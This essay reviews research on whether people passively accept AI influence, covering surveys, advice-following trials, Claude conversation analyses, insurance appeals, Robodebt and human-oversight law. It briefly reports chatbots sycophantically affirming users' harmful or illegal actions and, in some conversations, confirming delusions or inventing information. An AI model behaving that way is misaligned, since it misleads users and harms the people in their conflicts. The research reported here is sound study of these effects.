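In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,505 American adults about AI, including 1,163 users of language models. They conducted the survey from May 14 to 18, 2026, a few months after they canvassed the experts. They found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

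Of the same adults, 55% said they were not confident that other people would keep the ability to think critically and evaluate information, and 15% were confident. When asked to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36% agreed that it will free people to find more purpose.

The users also described their own habits.

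| What users of language models said | Share |
|---|---|
| They feel lazy, or that they are taking easy shortcuts, at least some of the time | 51% |
| They are growing overly dependent on the models for answers rather than thinking for themselves | 39% |
| They have felt manipulated | 22% |
| They check answers against sources other than language models | 66% |
| They have abandoned a particular chatbot because it performed badly | 51% |
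| They follow AI recommendations always, most of the time or sometimes | 73% |

On its web page about the poll, the Imagining the Digital Future Center reports only that users felt manipulated "at times", so the figure for manipulation could include both people who had one odd conversation and people who are constantly suspicious. The last row is also vague, because "sometimes" covers a person who once took a chatbot's advice on a restaurant.

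These answers count against the prediction that people will feel no need to be resilient, but they show little refusal. At least 20% of adults must have both used a language model in the past week and doubted that other people will keep thinking critically, because 65% and 55% add up to 120%. The overlap could be much larger. Rainie and Anderson's summary doesn't compare how much worried people and others use AI, which would better test whether unease changes behavior.

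Worry about AI may not change people's behavior partly because they worry mainly about its effect on others, which gives them little reason to stop using it themselves. Among users, 42% said AI had improved their own critical thinking and only 8% said it had made it worse. Since 39% said they were growing overly dependent, at least 31% of users think they rely on AI too much but don't think it has harmed their critical thinking. Media researchers have long known of a similar pattern, the third-person effect, in which people expect a message to influence others more than themselves.

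The people who abandoned a chatbot did so because it gave poor answers, and many probably went to a competitor. Their behavior fits sensible delegation better than resistance.

A second American poll found the same gap between attitudes and use. Morning Consult questioned 1,501 adults in late May for Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Morning Consult's Kyle Dropp said Americans were using AI for decisions about health, money and the law, but "trust hasn't caught up to usage."

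People may also ask for safeguards that they later switch off. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* summarizes answers from more than a thousand people around the world. About eight in ten preferred an AI system that asks permission before it acts in high-stakes matters, even if that makes it slower. Claude Code asks permission by default, but programmers who use it a lot turn the requests off in over 40% of sessions. The two groups differ, and editing code is usually less risky than moving money. But few of the survey respondents had yet had to approve a hundred requests in a day.

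### Following personal advice

The polls don't show how often people act on a chatbot's personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, and each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight groups, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The chatbot's instructions varied across these groups in how far they stressed safety, whether they called for concrete steps, and whether they included personal details about the participant. The ninth group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants came back and said whether they had followed the advice.

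Of those who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had tried its suggestion. So did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that many people will try a chatbot's suggestion even if they never brought it a problem. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share in the personal-problem group from 73.6% to 77.7%. Two other changes to its instructions made no reliable difference.

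Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned that people weren't more selective when the stakes were higher. They had AI systems rate the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and people followed even the advice with the highest ratings more than 60% of the time. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

That rate is high, but it doesn't necessarily mean participants were careless. Sensible advice about a severe problem may be to see a doctor, who can then check what the chatbot said. Participants also had weeks to ask a friend or change their minds. The advice seems to have been mostly harmless. The researchers reviewed the replies their safety filter had blocked and judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote might have been harmful. The trial therefore measures how often people follow advice that is probably acceptable,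 not how often they over-rely on a chatbot.

The 75.6% figure is also self-reported. Someone the chatbot told to exercise more could take one walk and truthfully say they had followed the advice, and some people may have said they followed it because they thought the researchers wanted that answer.

People with more experience of chatbots were more likely to follow the advice. This suggests that people don't grow warier as the novelty wears off, although those who find the advice useful are also more likely to keep asking for it.

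The advice did little for people's well-being. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the second session the two groups felt about the same. By then, about 6% to 8% of people in each group had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so their motivation to change something may explain the improvement better than the advice does.

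This lack of a lasting effect may help explain why people don't resist. If the advice had made them miserable, many would presumably have stopped asking for it, but people who feel much the same three weeks later have no reason to go back or to stay away.

Bad advice can also be pleasant. Stanford (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots often affirmed users' actions in personal conflicts, even when those actions were harmful or illegal. The users became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they preferred the chatbots that agreed with them. They had little reason to feel uneasy, since the other person in the conflict wasn't in the conversation.

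### Handing judgment to a chatbot

Following a suggestion is different from letting a chatbot decide what is true, what is right or what to do. *Who's in Charge?* looked for the latter in Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and graded each of three kinds of risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. The first rate in the table comes from Anthropic's summary, and the other two come from The Decoder.

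| Kind of risk | What counts as severe | How often it was severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 conversation in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates measure the risk of this effect, because the researchers usually couldn't see what a user really valued or did afterwards. They also looked for signs that the effect had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found such signs for beliefs in 48 conversations per 100,000 and for actions in 18 per 100,000. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

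About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with fewer than 1% of conversations on software, which made up about 40% of all use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that only about 6% of a later sample of a million conversations were requests for personal guidance. The overall rates are therefore low partly because people often use Claude for work with little personal judgment to give up.

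In conversations rated as at least moderately risky, users seldom pushed back. They asked what to say, answered "perfect" and returned for the next instruction. This is direct evidence of passive acceptance outside a laboratory, but it is partly circular, because the researchers rated a conversation as risky for actions or value judgments largely when the user was handing over the decision. Users who argued with Claude were therefore less likely to be included. The finding describes how people behave once they are deferring, so it can't show how many people defer.

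The researchers also make a useful distinction between deference and harm. A person who asks Claude which of two polite emails to send, and is happy with the choice, has deferred without acting against their own values.

Users' ratings show that contentment can turn into displeasure once people see the damage. Riskier conversations got higher ratings even when there were signs that users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. But ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then told Claude that it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition.

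Logs like these have other limits. They cover one company's chatbot, and the researchers studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell a person who defers every day from one who deferred once. Another AI model graded the conversations, and its grades were within one grade of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one grade is the difference between mild and moderate. The increase in risk over time comes from a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Above all, people who avoid chatbots because they distrust them leave no conversations to study.

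### Denials that few people appeal

When an institution makes the decision, people usually refuse by contesting it, which leaves records. Some of the best come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people. Its insurers require doctors to get approval before providing certain kinds of care.

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That comes to roughly 470,000 appeals, of which 380,000 succeeded, and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

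KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that 67% of appeals succeeded in 2025. It covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so the lower figure doesn't show that appeals have become harder to win. The 2025 data don't include the share of denials that people appealed, so the latest figure for that share is 11.5%.

Insurers use AI to review some requests, but KFF's figures don't separate those from requests that only people reviewed. The figures so far show how people respond to a large institution's refusal, whether or not AI was involved.

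A low appeal rate can have many causes other than acceptance. Some patients don't know they can appeal, or are too ill to try. Others may have a doctor who can offer a different treatment that the insurer will cover. KFF notes that appealing can be complicated and time-consuming. And some patients may think the insurer is right.

The figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires approval for far fewer services, do not fit the idea that people appeal whenever they have a good chance of winning. If people did this, appeals would be most common where they succeed most often.

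| Type of service, 2022 | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

Hardly anyone appealed denials of equipment, such as a powered wheelchair, although nearly two-thirds of those who did were successful. The success rate may be high partly because only people with very strong cases appealed. If so, many of the other denials would have been upheld on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, too, the 3.6 million denials that weren't appealed probably involved weaker cases on average. But even if appeals against them had succeeded only half as often as the appeals that were made, patients would have won about 1.5 million more.

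The share of Medicare Advantage denials that are appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, a sign that resistance is growing, though slowly. More than eight in ten appeals succeeded each year over that period, yet nearly nine in ten denials still went unchallenged.

### How resignation can look like acceptance

Scholars of privacy have long faced a similar puzzle, known as the "privacy paradox". People tell pollsters that they care about their privacy and then give their data to almost any company that asks. One interpretation is that they don't really care. In 2019, Draper and Turow proposed another, digital resignation, in which people care but have given up.

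In 2015, Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy surveyed about 1,500 Americans and counted people as resigned if they agreed with two statements: that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and that they had come to accept having little control over it. Fifty-eight percent agreed with both. If the survey had included only the statement about acceptance, most of these people would have seemed content.

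Draper and Turow also point out that companies benefit from the resignation their practices encourage. A company does not have to forbid objections if its customers already believe that objecting is pointless.

This can lead sensible people to give up on appeals they would probably win. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a $1,000 scan. The patient expects an appeal to take ten hours and values her time at $25 an hour, so appealing would cost her $250 and is worth doing if her chance of success is above 25%. If she assumes that only one appeal in ten succeeds, the appeal is worth $100 to her and she reasonably drops it. If her real chance is 67%, the appeal is worth $670, and she has dropped it only because her estimate was too low.

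KFF's figures don't show how many patients think like this, because insurers report what patients did and not why. But if many do, printing the success rate of appeals on every denial letter should lead more patients to appeal. Patients who accept the decision or are too ill to appeal would not respond.

### Exam grades, welfare debts and delivery apps

Sometimes people who have put up with a system turn against it quickly. In 2020 the British government canceled school exams because of the pandemic. In England, teachers estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a formula that relied heavily on the school's results in earlier years. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, its best physics student was unlikely to get that grade. The formula had little effect on grades in very small classes,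 which are more common in private schools.

Students received their A-level grades, which decide university places, on August 13. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students protested outside the education ministry, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm, and on August 17 the government restored the teachers' grades. Scotland's government had reversed a similar decision a few days earlier.

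It isn't clear how much the students objected to the algorithm itself. Its grades were slightly more generous overall than the previous year's, with about 28% at the top two levels compared with 25%, but teachers had put about 38% there. Hardly anyone protested about the few grades the formula had raised. Students who had lost a university place wanted it back, and would probably have been just as angry if a committee had taken it away.

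Australians took far longer to defeat the system they called Robodebt. From 2016, the government used software to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. The software took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, and calculate that she owed money. She would then have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

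Many people paid debts they didn't owe. Others published their stories online under the slogan "Not My Debt", and some appealed. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt, but each such ruling applied to one person and stayed private. The government didn't appeal to a higher level, where a decision would have been public, and kept sending letters. It didn't concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, after lawyers had brought a test case to the Federal Court. The following year it promised to refund about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts, and a royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel".

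Some people won individual appeals, but that didn't stop the scheme. This complicates the idea that people will adapt as they learn from failures, because a government or company can settle the complaints it receives and keep treating everyone else as before.

Workers have found ways to push back against algorithms without an official appeal. On many driving and delivery apps, an algorithm assigns jobs and sets the pay, and workers may have no manager to phone. In 2019, drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport near Washington told a local television station that they switched off their Uber and Lyft apps together for a minute or two. The apparent shortage pushed fares up, and the drivers then logged back in to get the higher fares. Couriers for DoorDash later ran a campaign called #DeclineNow, urging one another to reject deliveries that paid less than about $7 so that the app would have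 to offer more.

These workers were hardly passive, since they watched the algorithm closely enough to learn how it behaved. But they still let it send them jobs, and they were bargaining over its terms. Their tactic is fragile because a driver who stays online while everyone else logs off may get the next passenger without waiting. DoorDash also gave certain advantages to couriers who accepted most of their offers, which made it harder for anyone who needed steady work to refuse.

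### What made resistance possible

In all three cases, people could see the harm, it affected many of them together, they knew whom to blame, and they had some way to get it reversed. The table compares these cases with two where people mostly didn't resist, and with the case of Calvin Alexander, whose risk score ruled out a parole hearing.

| Case | Visible harm | Many people hit together | Someone to blame | A route to redress |
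|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | Yes, at once | Yes, on one morning | Ministers and Ofqual | Ministers could restore the teachers' grades |
| Robodebt | Yes, though many couldn't tell that the debt was wrong | Many, but letter by letter | The government | The courts, after several years |
| Driving and delivery apps | Yes, on every job | Yes, often in the same parking lot | The company | Refusing jobs together |
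| Medicare Advantage denials | Yes | Millions, but separately | The insurer | An appeal, which usually works |
| Calvin Alexander's parole hearing | Yes | Other prisoners, but separately | The state | None that officials told him of |
| A chatbot's personal advice | Seldom | Seldom | The company, or oneself for listening | Usually only to stop using it |

Whether people resist seems to depend a lot on whether they get bad news at the same time and can compare it. Thousands of teenagers got bad news from the exam formula on the same day, and they could compare grades with their friends by lunchtime. Patients who lose a scan or a nursing home stay have just as much reason to be angry, but each learns about it alone. The people who received Robodebt letters were also alone at first, but the website that collected their stories helped them discover that the mistake was not theirs.

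These cases can't prove that the four conditions cause resistance. People remember the exam grades and Robodebt because the protesters won, and there may be forgotten cases in which all four conditions held and nobody resisted. Students and their parents also had more political influence than most people on benefits, which may explain some of the difference between four days and more than three years. A fairer test would start with a list of automated systems that made serious mistakes and count how many people contested each one.

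If the four conditions matter, people are likely to resist AI influence in some situations and accept it in others. Advice from a chatbot meets few of the conditions, so people may keep taking it without much resistance even if they dislike AI in general. A faulty system that decides about thousands of people on the same day is much more likely to provoke a revolt. An institution could reduce that risk, without improving the system, by sending out its decisions a few at a time and settling quietly with anyone who complains.

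### Campaigns against AI in late 2026

Organized opposition to AI was easy to find by the end of 2026. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes growing movements among scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. Devlin wrote in *Down with AI doom* (October 2026) that her institute at King's College London had found resistance among the British public to the rapid imposition of chatbots and similar technology. She thinks people are frustrated because AI is "used on" them as well as by them, and because they have no say in how companies shape it.

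Much of this opposition is about jobs or local data centers rather than AI making decisions. People who campaign on these issues may have no objection to a bank using software to judge loans, and blocking a data center wouldn't help anyone the bank had turned down.

Some campaigns do bring up AI's role in decisions. The first demand in Ekō's petition *Say No To Reckless AI*, which aims for a million signatures, is that humans "remain in control of the decisions that shape our lives". The British group Pull The Plug called a march through London for December 5, 2026, to demand more regulation of AI and more democratic control over it. Its reasons included surveillance, harm to people who deal with the social and justice systems, misinformation, copyright and the environment.

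Both campaigns address lawmakers. Neither asks supporters to reject a particular system's decisions, as the DoorDash couriers did, or demands that a government reverse decisions it has already made, as the students did in 2020. Signing a petition is free and takes a minute, so even a million signatures would be weak evidence of how many people would turn down an interview conducted by software when they needed the job. But the campaign could matter even if some signers would accept such an interview. If it led to a law against these interviews, applicants who had never heard of the petition would no longer have to decide whether to accept one.

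Devlin also recommends smaller acts of refusal, such as not generating pointless AI images and ignoring unreliable AI summaries. These acts can't undo a decision an insurer or employer has already made.

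## What resilience would require and which measures help

Ignoring an unreliable AI summary takes little resilience. Noticing that a trusted system has started making mistakes is harder, as is doing the system's work when it fails. People who say that AI will test human resilience may mean that everyone will have to tolerate a great deal of change or resist some of it.

### Coping and agency

Tauchnitz, a social ethics researcher at the University of Lucerne, distinguishes two meanings of resilience in her 2026 essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center. Coping resilience, which she calls adaptive resilience, is the ability to keep functioning under pressure, recover quickly and adjust. Agency-based resilience is the ability to judge the conditions one is adapting to, refuse them if necessary, and act with others to change them.

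The center's executive summary credits this passage to Angela Butts Chester, a pastoral counselor, but it comes from Tauchnitz's essay. In her own essay, Butts Chester (2026) warns that people may "passively adapt in ways that erode agency, dignity and resilience." She considers unexamined delegation a greater ethical risk than malicious AI.

Someone who accepts AI passively can have plenty of coping resilience but very little agency. Suppose software sets a nurse's shifts. She learns its patterns, arranges childcare around them and sleeps well. Then it starts giving her only a day's notice, and she rearranges everything again. She has coped both times, but she would show agency by asking for the reason, refusing a shift or complaining with her colleagues.

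Tauchnitz worries that AI will strengthen coping while weakening agency. She argues that frustration and unease have often driven people to demand change, so a system that removes everyday frustrations may also remove the motive to object. The English exam protests fit her view, since the students were furious. But she gives no example of AI soothing people who would otherwise have protested. She also thinks a society needs both kinds of resilience, because people who challenge everything but cannot cope will wear themselves out.

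### Feeling no need for resilience

The center infers in its summary that people who accept AI passively will feel no need to be resilient. That may be right, but people can need resilience without feeling the need. Suppose a store manager has happily let software order the stock for three years. The software fails the week before Christmas, and nobody remembers which suppliers deliver on Saturdays. The store had needed someone with this knowledge for all three years, but nobody felt the need until then.

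An outage is obvious, but if the software had slowly started ordering too few batteries, the manager might have felt fine for months. Her contentment showed only that she could cope while the system worked. People also misjudge their own abilities. Participants in the MIT news experiment felt they were improving when they were getting worse.

Some people who passively accept AI influence need little resilience. If a film service makes a bad recommendation, its customer wastes an evening. How much resilience someone needs depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone else could step in, and people can't reliably judge either by how they feel.

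### Signs of agency

The number of objections people raise to a system is a poor measure of their agency, because someone who never objects may have had nothing to object to. A better measure is whether people act when they have good reason to, for example by catching an error, deciding without the system, contesting a decision or switching the system off.

| Sign | How to look for it | What could mislead |
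|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Mix known errors into the system's output | People who reject everything also catch every error, so count the good output they reject |
| Deciding without the system | Have people do some of the work unaided from time to time | They may not try, or may never have had the skill |
| Contesting | Find out what share of wrong decisions people challenge | A large number of appeals may include few of the wrong decisions |
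| Switching it off | See whether people stop using a system that gets worse, and can carry on | They may not have permission to stop |

Suppose a housing office wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 100 people appeal. The same number of appeals could leave 20 mistakes unchallenged, if 80 of those people were wrongly refused, or 90, if only ten were. To find out, someone would have to recheck a random sample of all the refusals, including ones that nobody appealed.

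In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report, Greg Sherwin proposes a way to look for several of these signs at once. He suggests that people may need tests like "chaos engineering," the practice at some technology companies of deliberately disrupting their own systems to find weaknesses. He compares such tests to a Dutch custom of leaving children in a forest to find their own way back. A company could run a milder test by switching off its scheduling software for an afternoon.

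Someone who delegates sensibly can pass all these tests. The store manager could follow good software all year and still show agency by noticing when it made a mistake and ordering the batteries herself.

### Making people decide first

Designers can add features, called cognitive forcing functions, that make people stop and think before they accept a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 Americans recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for three meals in four.

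The first of the three forcing designs made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, then let them change their answer. The second showed the advice only if they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. In the comparison designs, people either saw the advice and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
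|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but it didn't improve people's results overall. On the meals the AI got wrong, people using forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. The figures imply that on meals the AI got right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. That drop may have cancelled most of the gain on the meals the AI got wrong.

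Deciding before seeing the AI's advice worked no better than having to click or wait for it, so a pause may matter as much as committing to an answer. Pausing also takes time, and people found the forcing designs more complex. They tended to handle wrong advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less, so a company that wants high user ratings has a reason to leave those designs out.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy hard thinking gained more on the full task, which required choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups gained about equally on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove. Forcing may therefore do less for people who are more inclined to be passive, at least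 on harder tasks.

Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list forcing and getting a second opinion among the measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. The experiment had 373 people judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

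Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on the longer texts that language models produce in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI system's plan and draft, and planted an error in three of the plans. Before giving a final verdict on the draft, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed, and a third had to do both. A control group just clicked "Proceed."

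Ghosh and colleagues report in their abstract that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but this holds only in comparison with the what-if question. Neither group differed reliably from the control group, who clicked "Proceed." After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found that people asked about assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether a safeguard worked, since they considered the what-if question more helpful although the people who got it accepted faulty drafts most often.

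When the advice is good, making people decide first may only slow them down. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors a customized version of GPT-4 and up to six written cases based on real patients. Doctors who assessed each case before consulting the AI system scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing its analysis. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

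Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half once Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether deciding first protects doctors from bad advice. The 75% score for first answers does measure how well these doctors did without AI, so a hospital that recorded first answers could look for lost skill without separate tests.

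Recording an answer first can also bias the AI system's second opinion. The researchers had instructed the system to assess the case independently, but its analysis showed signs of drifting toward the answer the doctor had typed in. A doctor could avoid this by writing the answer somewhere the system can't read it.

### Answering for mistakes and practicing for failures

People may also check more carefully if they expect to be held accountable for the result. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students using an automated aid in a flight simulation made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding clerks accountable only for speed is unlikely to have the same effect.

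Imposing accountability doesn't always work. In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Perhaps these pilots were more careful people to begin with, in which case making others feel accountable might achieve little.

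Training can expose people to the errors that a reliable machine rarely makes. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen its mistakes later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice. They still didn't check everything, and the experiment was too small to estimate the benefit precisely.

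Warning people about errors is much easier than having them practice with errors, which probably explains why chatbots come with warnings. A chatbot version of Bahner's training would give new users a few convincing answers, then show them which ones were wrong. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues got similar feedback on which defects they had missed, and they then fixed more of the hidden ones.

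Handing the work back to people now and then may also help them notice when automation fails. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people fly a simulation for three 30-minute sessions while an automated system monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, people were poor at noticing the system's failures. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Another group did so only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. When the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

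Ten minutes out of 90 is little time to give up, and the second group's version spares people who are still paying attention. Handing work back also gives people practice, as the pastor would get from writing every other sermon unaided. But the experiment lasted only an hour and a half, so nobody can tell from it how often a pastor or a radiologist would need to take over.

Seeing others check AI answers might also help. In Biswas's simulation, over-reliance fell when simulated users could see others verify answers, or when unchecked use became less visible. An office could show on each document who had checked the AI's work, though some employees would probably mark work as checked without checking it.

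### Why explanations often fail

In experiments, explanations have not reliably helped people reject an AI's bad advice, even though seeing a machine's reasons would seem to make the bad ones easier to spot. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who immediately saw an explanation still followed most of the wrong advice. In the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, neither common types of explanation nor showing how uncertain the AI was had a clear effect on whether people relied on the AI appropriately. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

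Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can keep a dog. She can check the answer in seconds if the chatbot quotes the pet clause in her lease and gives the page number, but if it writes five paragraphs on tenancy law, she would need to learn some law to find any mistake. The finding fits the argument that people accept advice to save effort, and it suggests that a good reference often helps more than a long explanation.

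*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to language-model advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and implying an answer without stating it. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the advice. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports a way to reduce reliance without interrupting the writer, but people who rely less on AI may reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

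### Rights of appeal

None of these measures would have helped Calvin Alexander get a parole hearing, because the state had already made his risk score final. People subject to a decision need someone with the power to change it. Rotenberg (2026), who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, calls this contestability and argues that explaining a decision does little for people who can't challenge it.

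Rotenberg wants institutions to tell people when they use an automated system, give them the relevant information and let them reach a human decision-maker. He also wants someone to be able to correct the outcome and hold the institution responsible for harm. Courts, regulators and ombudspersons should, in his view, look for bias and error in complex systems, because he doesn't expect individuals to find them on their own. He would ban some uses, such as social scoring and mass biometric surveillance.

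Barrio (2026), who teaches law and business at Queen Mary University of London, distinguishes coping from resilience much as Tauchnitz does. He expects many people to learn how to phrase their appeals and adjust their behavior to suit an algorithm. He considers this closer to coping, because resilience requires the ability to step outside the system and refuse unjust results. He thinks the law has to protect people who challenge powerful institutions, because doing so can be risky. He also thinks contesting a decision should be normal and require no technical expertise.

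The evidence from health insurance supports both writers up to a point. Most Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, so a right of appeal can be valuable, but patients and doctors leave nearly nine in ten denials unchallenged. A right that people must exercise individually mostly helps those who know about it and have the energy to use it.

### Whether human review works

Rotenberg warns that human review may become a formality. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks it often already is. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies require. They often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides can make decisions worse. He also thinks such policies do harm, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee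 who supposedly oversees it.

Much of the research on complacency and automation bias supports Green, though the hotline workers in Allegheny County did sometimes catch bad scores. His criticism applies more strongly to routine oversight than to appeals. Suppose a benefits office's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. Its reviewers correct 60% of the wrong decisions they see but reverse 10% of the right ones. The table compares reviewing every decision with reviewing only 100 appeals, half of them against wrong decisions.

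| | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Original errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 120 | 980 | 80 |
| Review 100 appeals | 30 | 5 | 170 |

The same reviewers do far more harm than good in the first case but help on balance in the second, because a much higher share of appealed decisions are mistaken. An appellant can also supply facts the software never had. But appeals leave most errors uncorrected, which is why Rotenberg's regulators matter. An auditor who found that the software always miscounted part-time wages could have the office correct every affected decision, including those about people who never complained.

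Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would at least make officials test whether the people overseeing the algorithm can catch its errors. It would also take time, during which the agency might be using a human process that is worse than the algorithm.

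### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

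Overseers can do little without the powers to override and stop a system, which match two of the signs of agency. Awareness is a weaker safeguard. In Skitka's study, teaching students about automation errors prevented only some of those errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably achieve more if regulators expected companies to test their overseers with planted errors and show that they catch them.

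Article 14 mainly concerns people who oversee a system or take its advice. People subject to a system's decisions may get more protection from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. In many cases where it allows them, people have a right to human intervention and can contest the result. An institution might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the machine decides. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

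Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, the article would have applied for only four months on the original timetable and would still be at least a year away on the later one, so there is hardly any experience to judge it by.

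Lawmakers can't always wait for such experience. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. Requiring companies to test their safeguards avoids some of this problem because the tests produce evidence.

### Whether institutions should come first

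The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that the "vast majority" of its experts want a coordinated resilience infrastructure, and calls this an "institutions-first" agenda. None of its published multiple-choice results covers the question. Only about 65% of the respondents wrote essays, so even if every essayist agreed, they would not be a vast majority of the experts. Still, the idea is clearly popular among the essayists. *The Essays* has a chapter of 41 essays, by Vergne, Verhulst and colleagues, that proposes measures such as independent testing, antitrust action and workplace rules.

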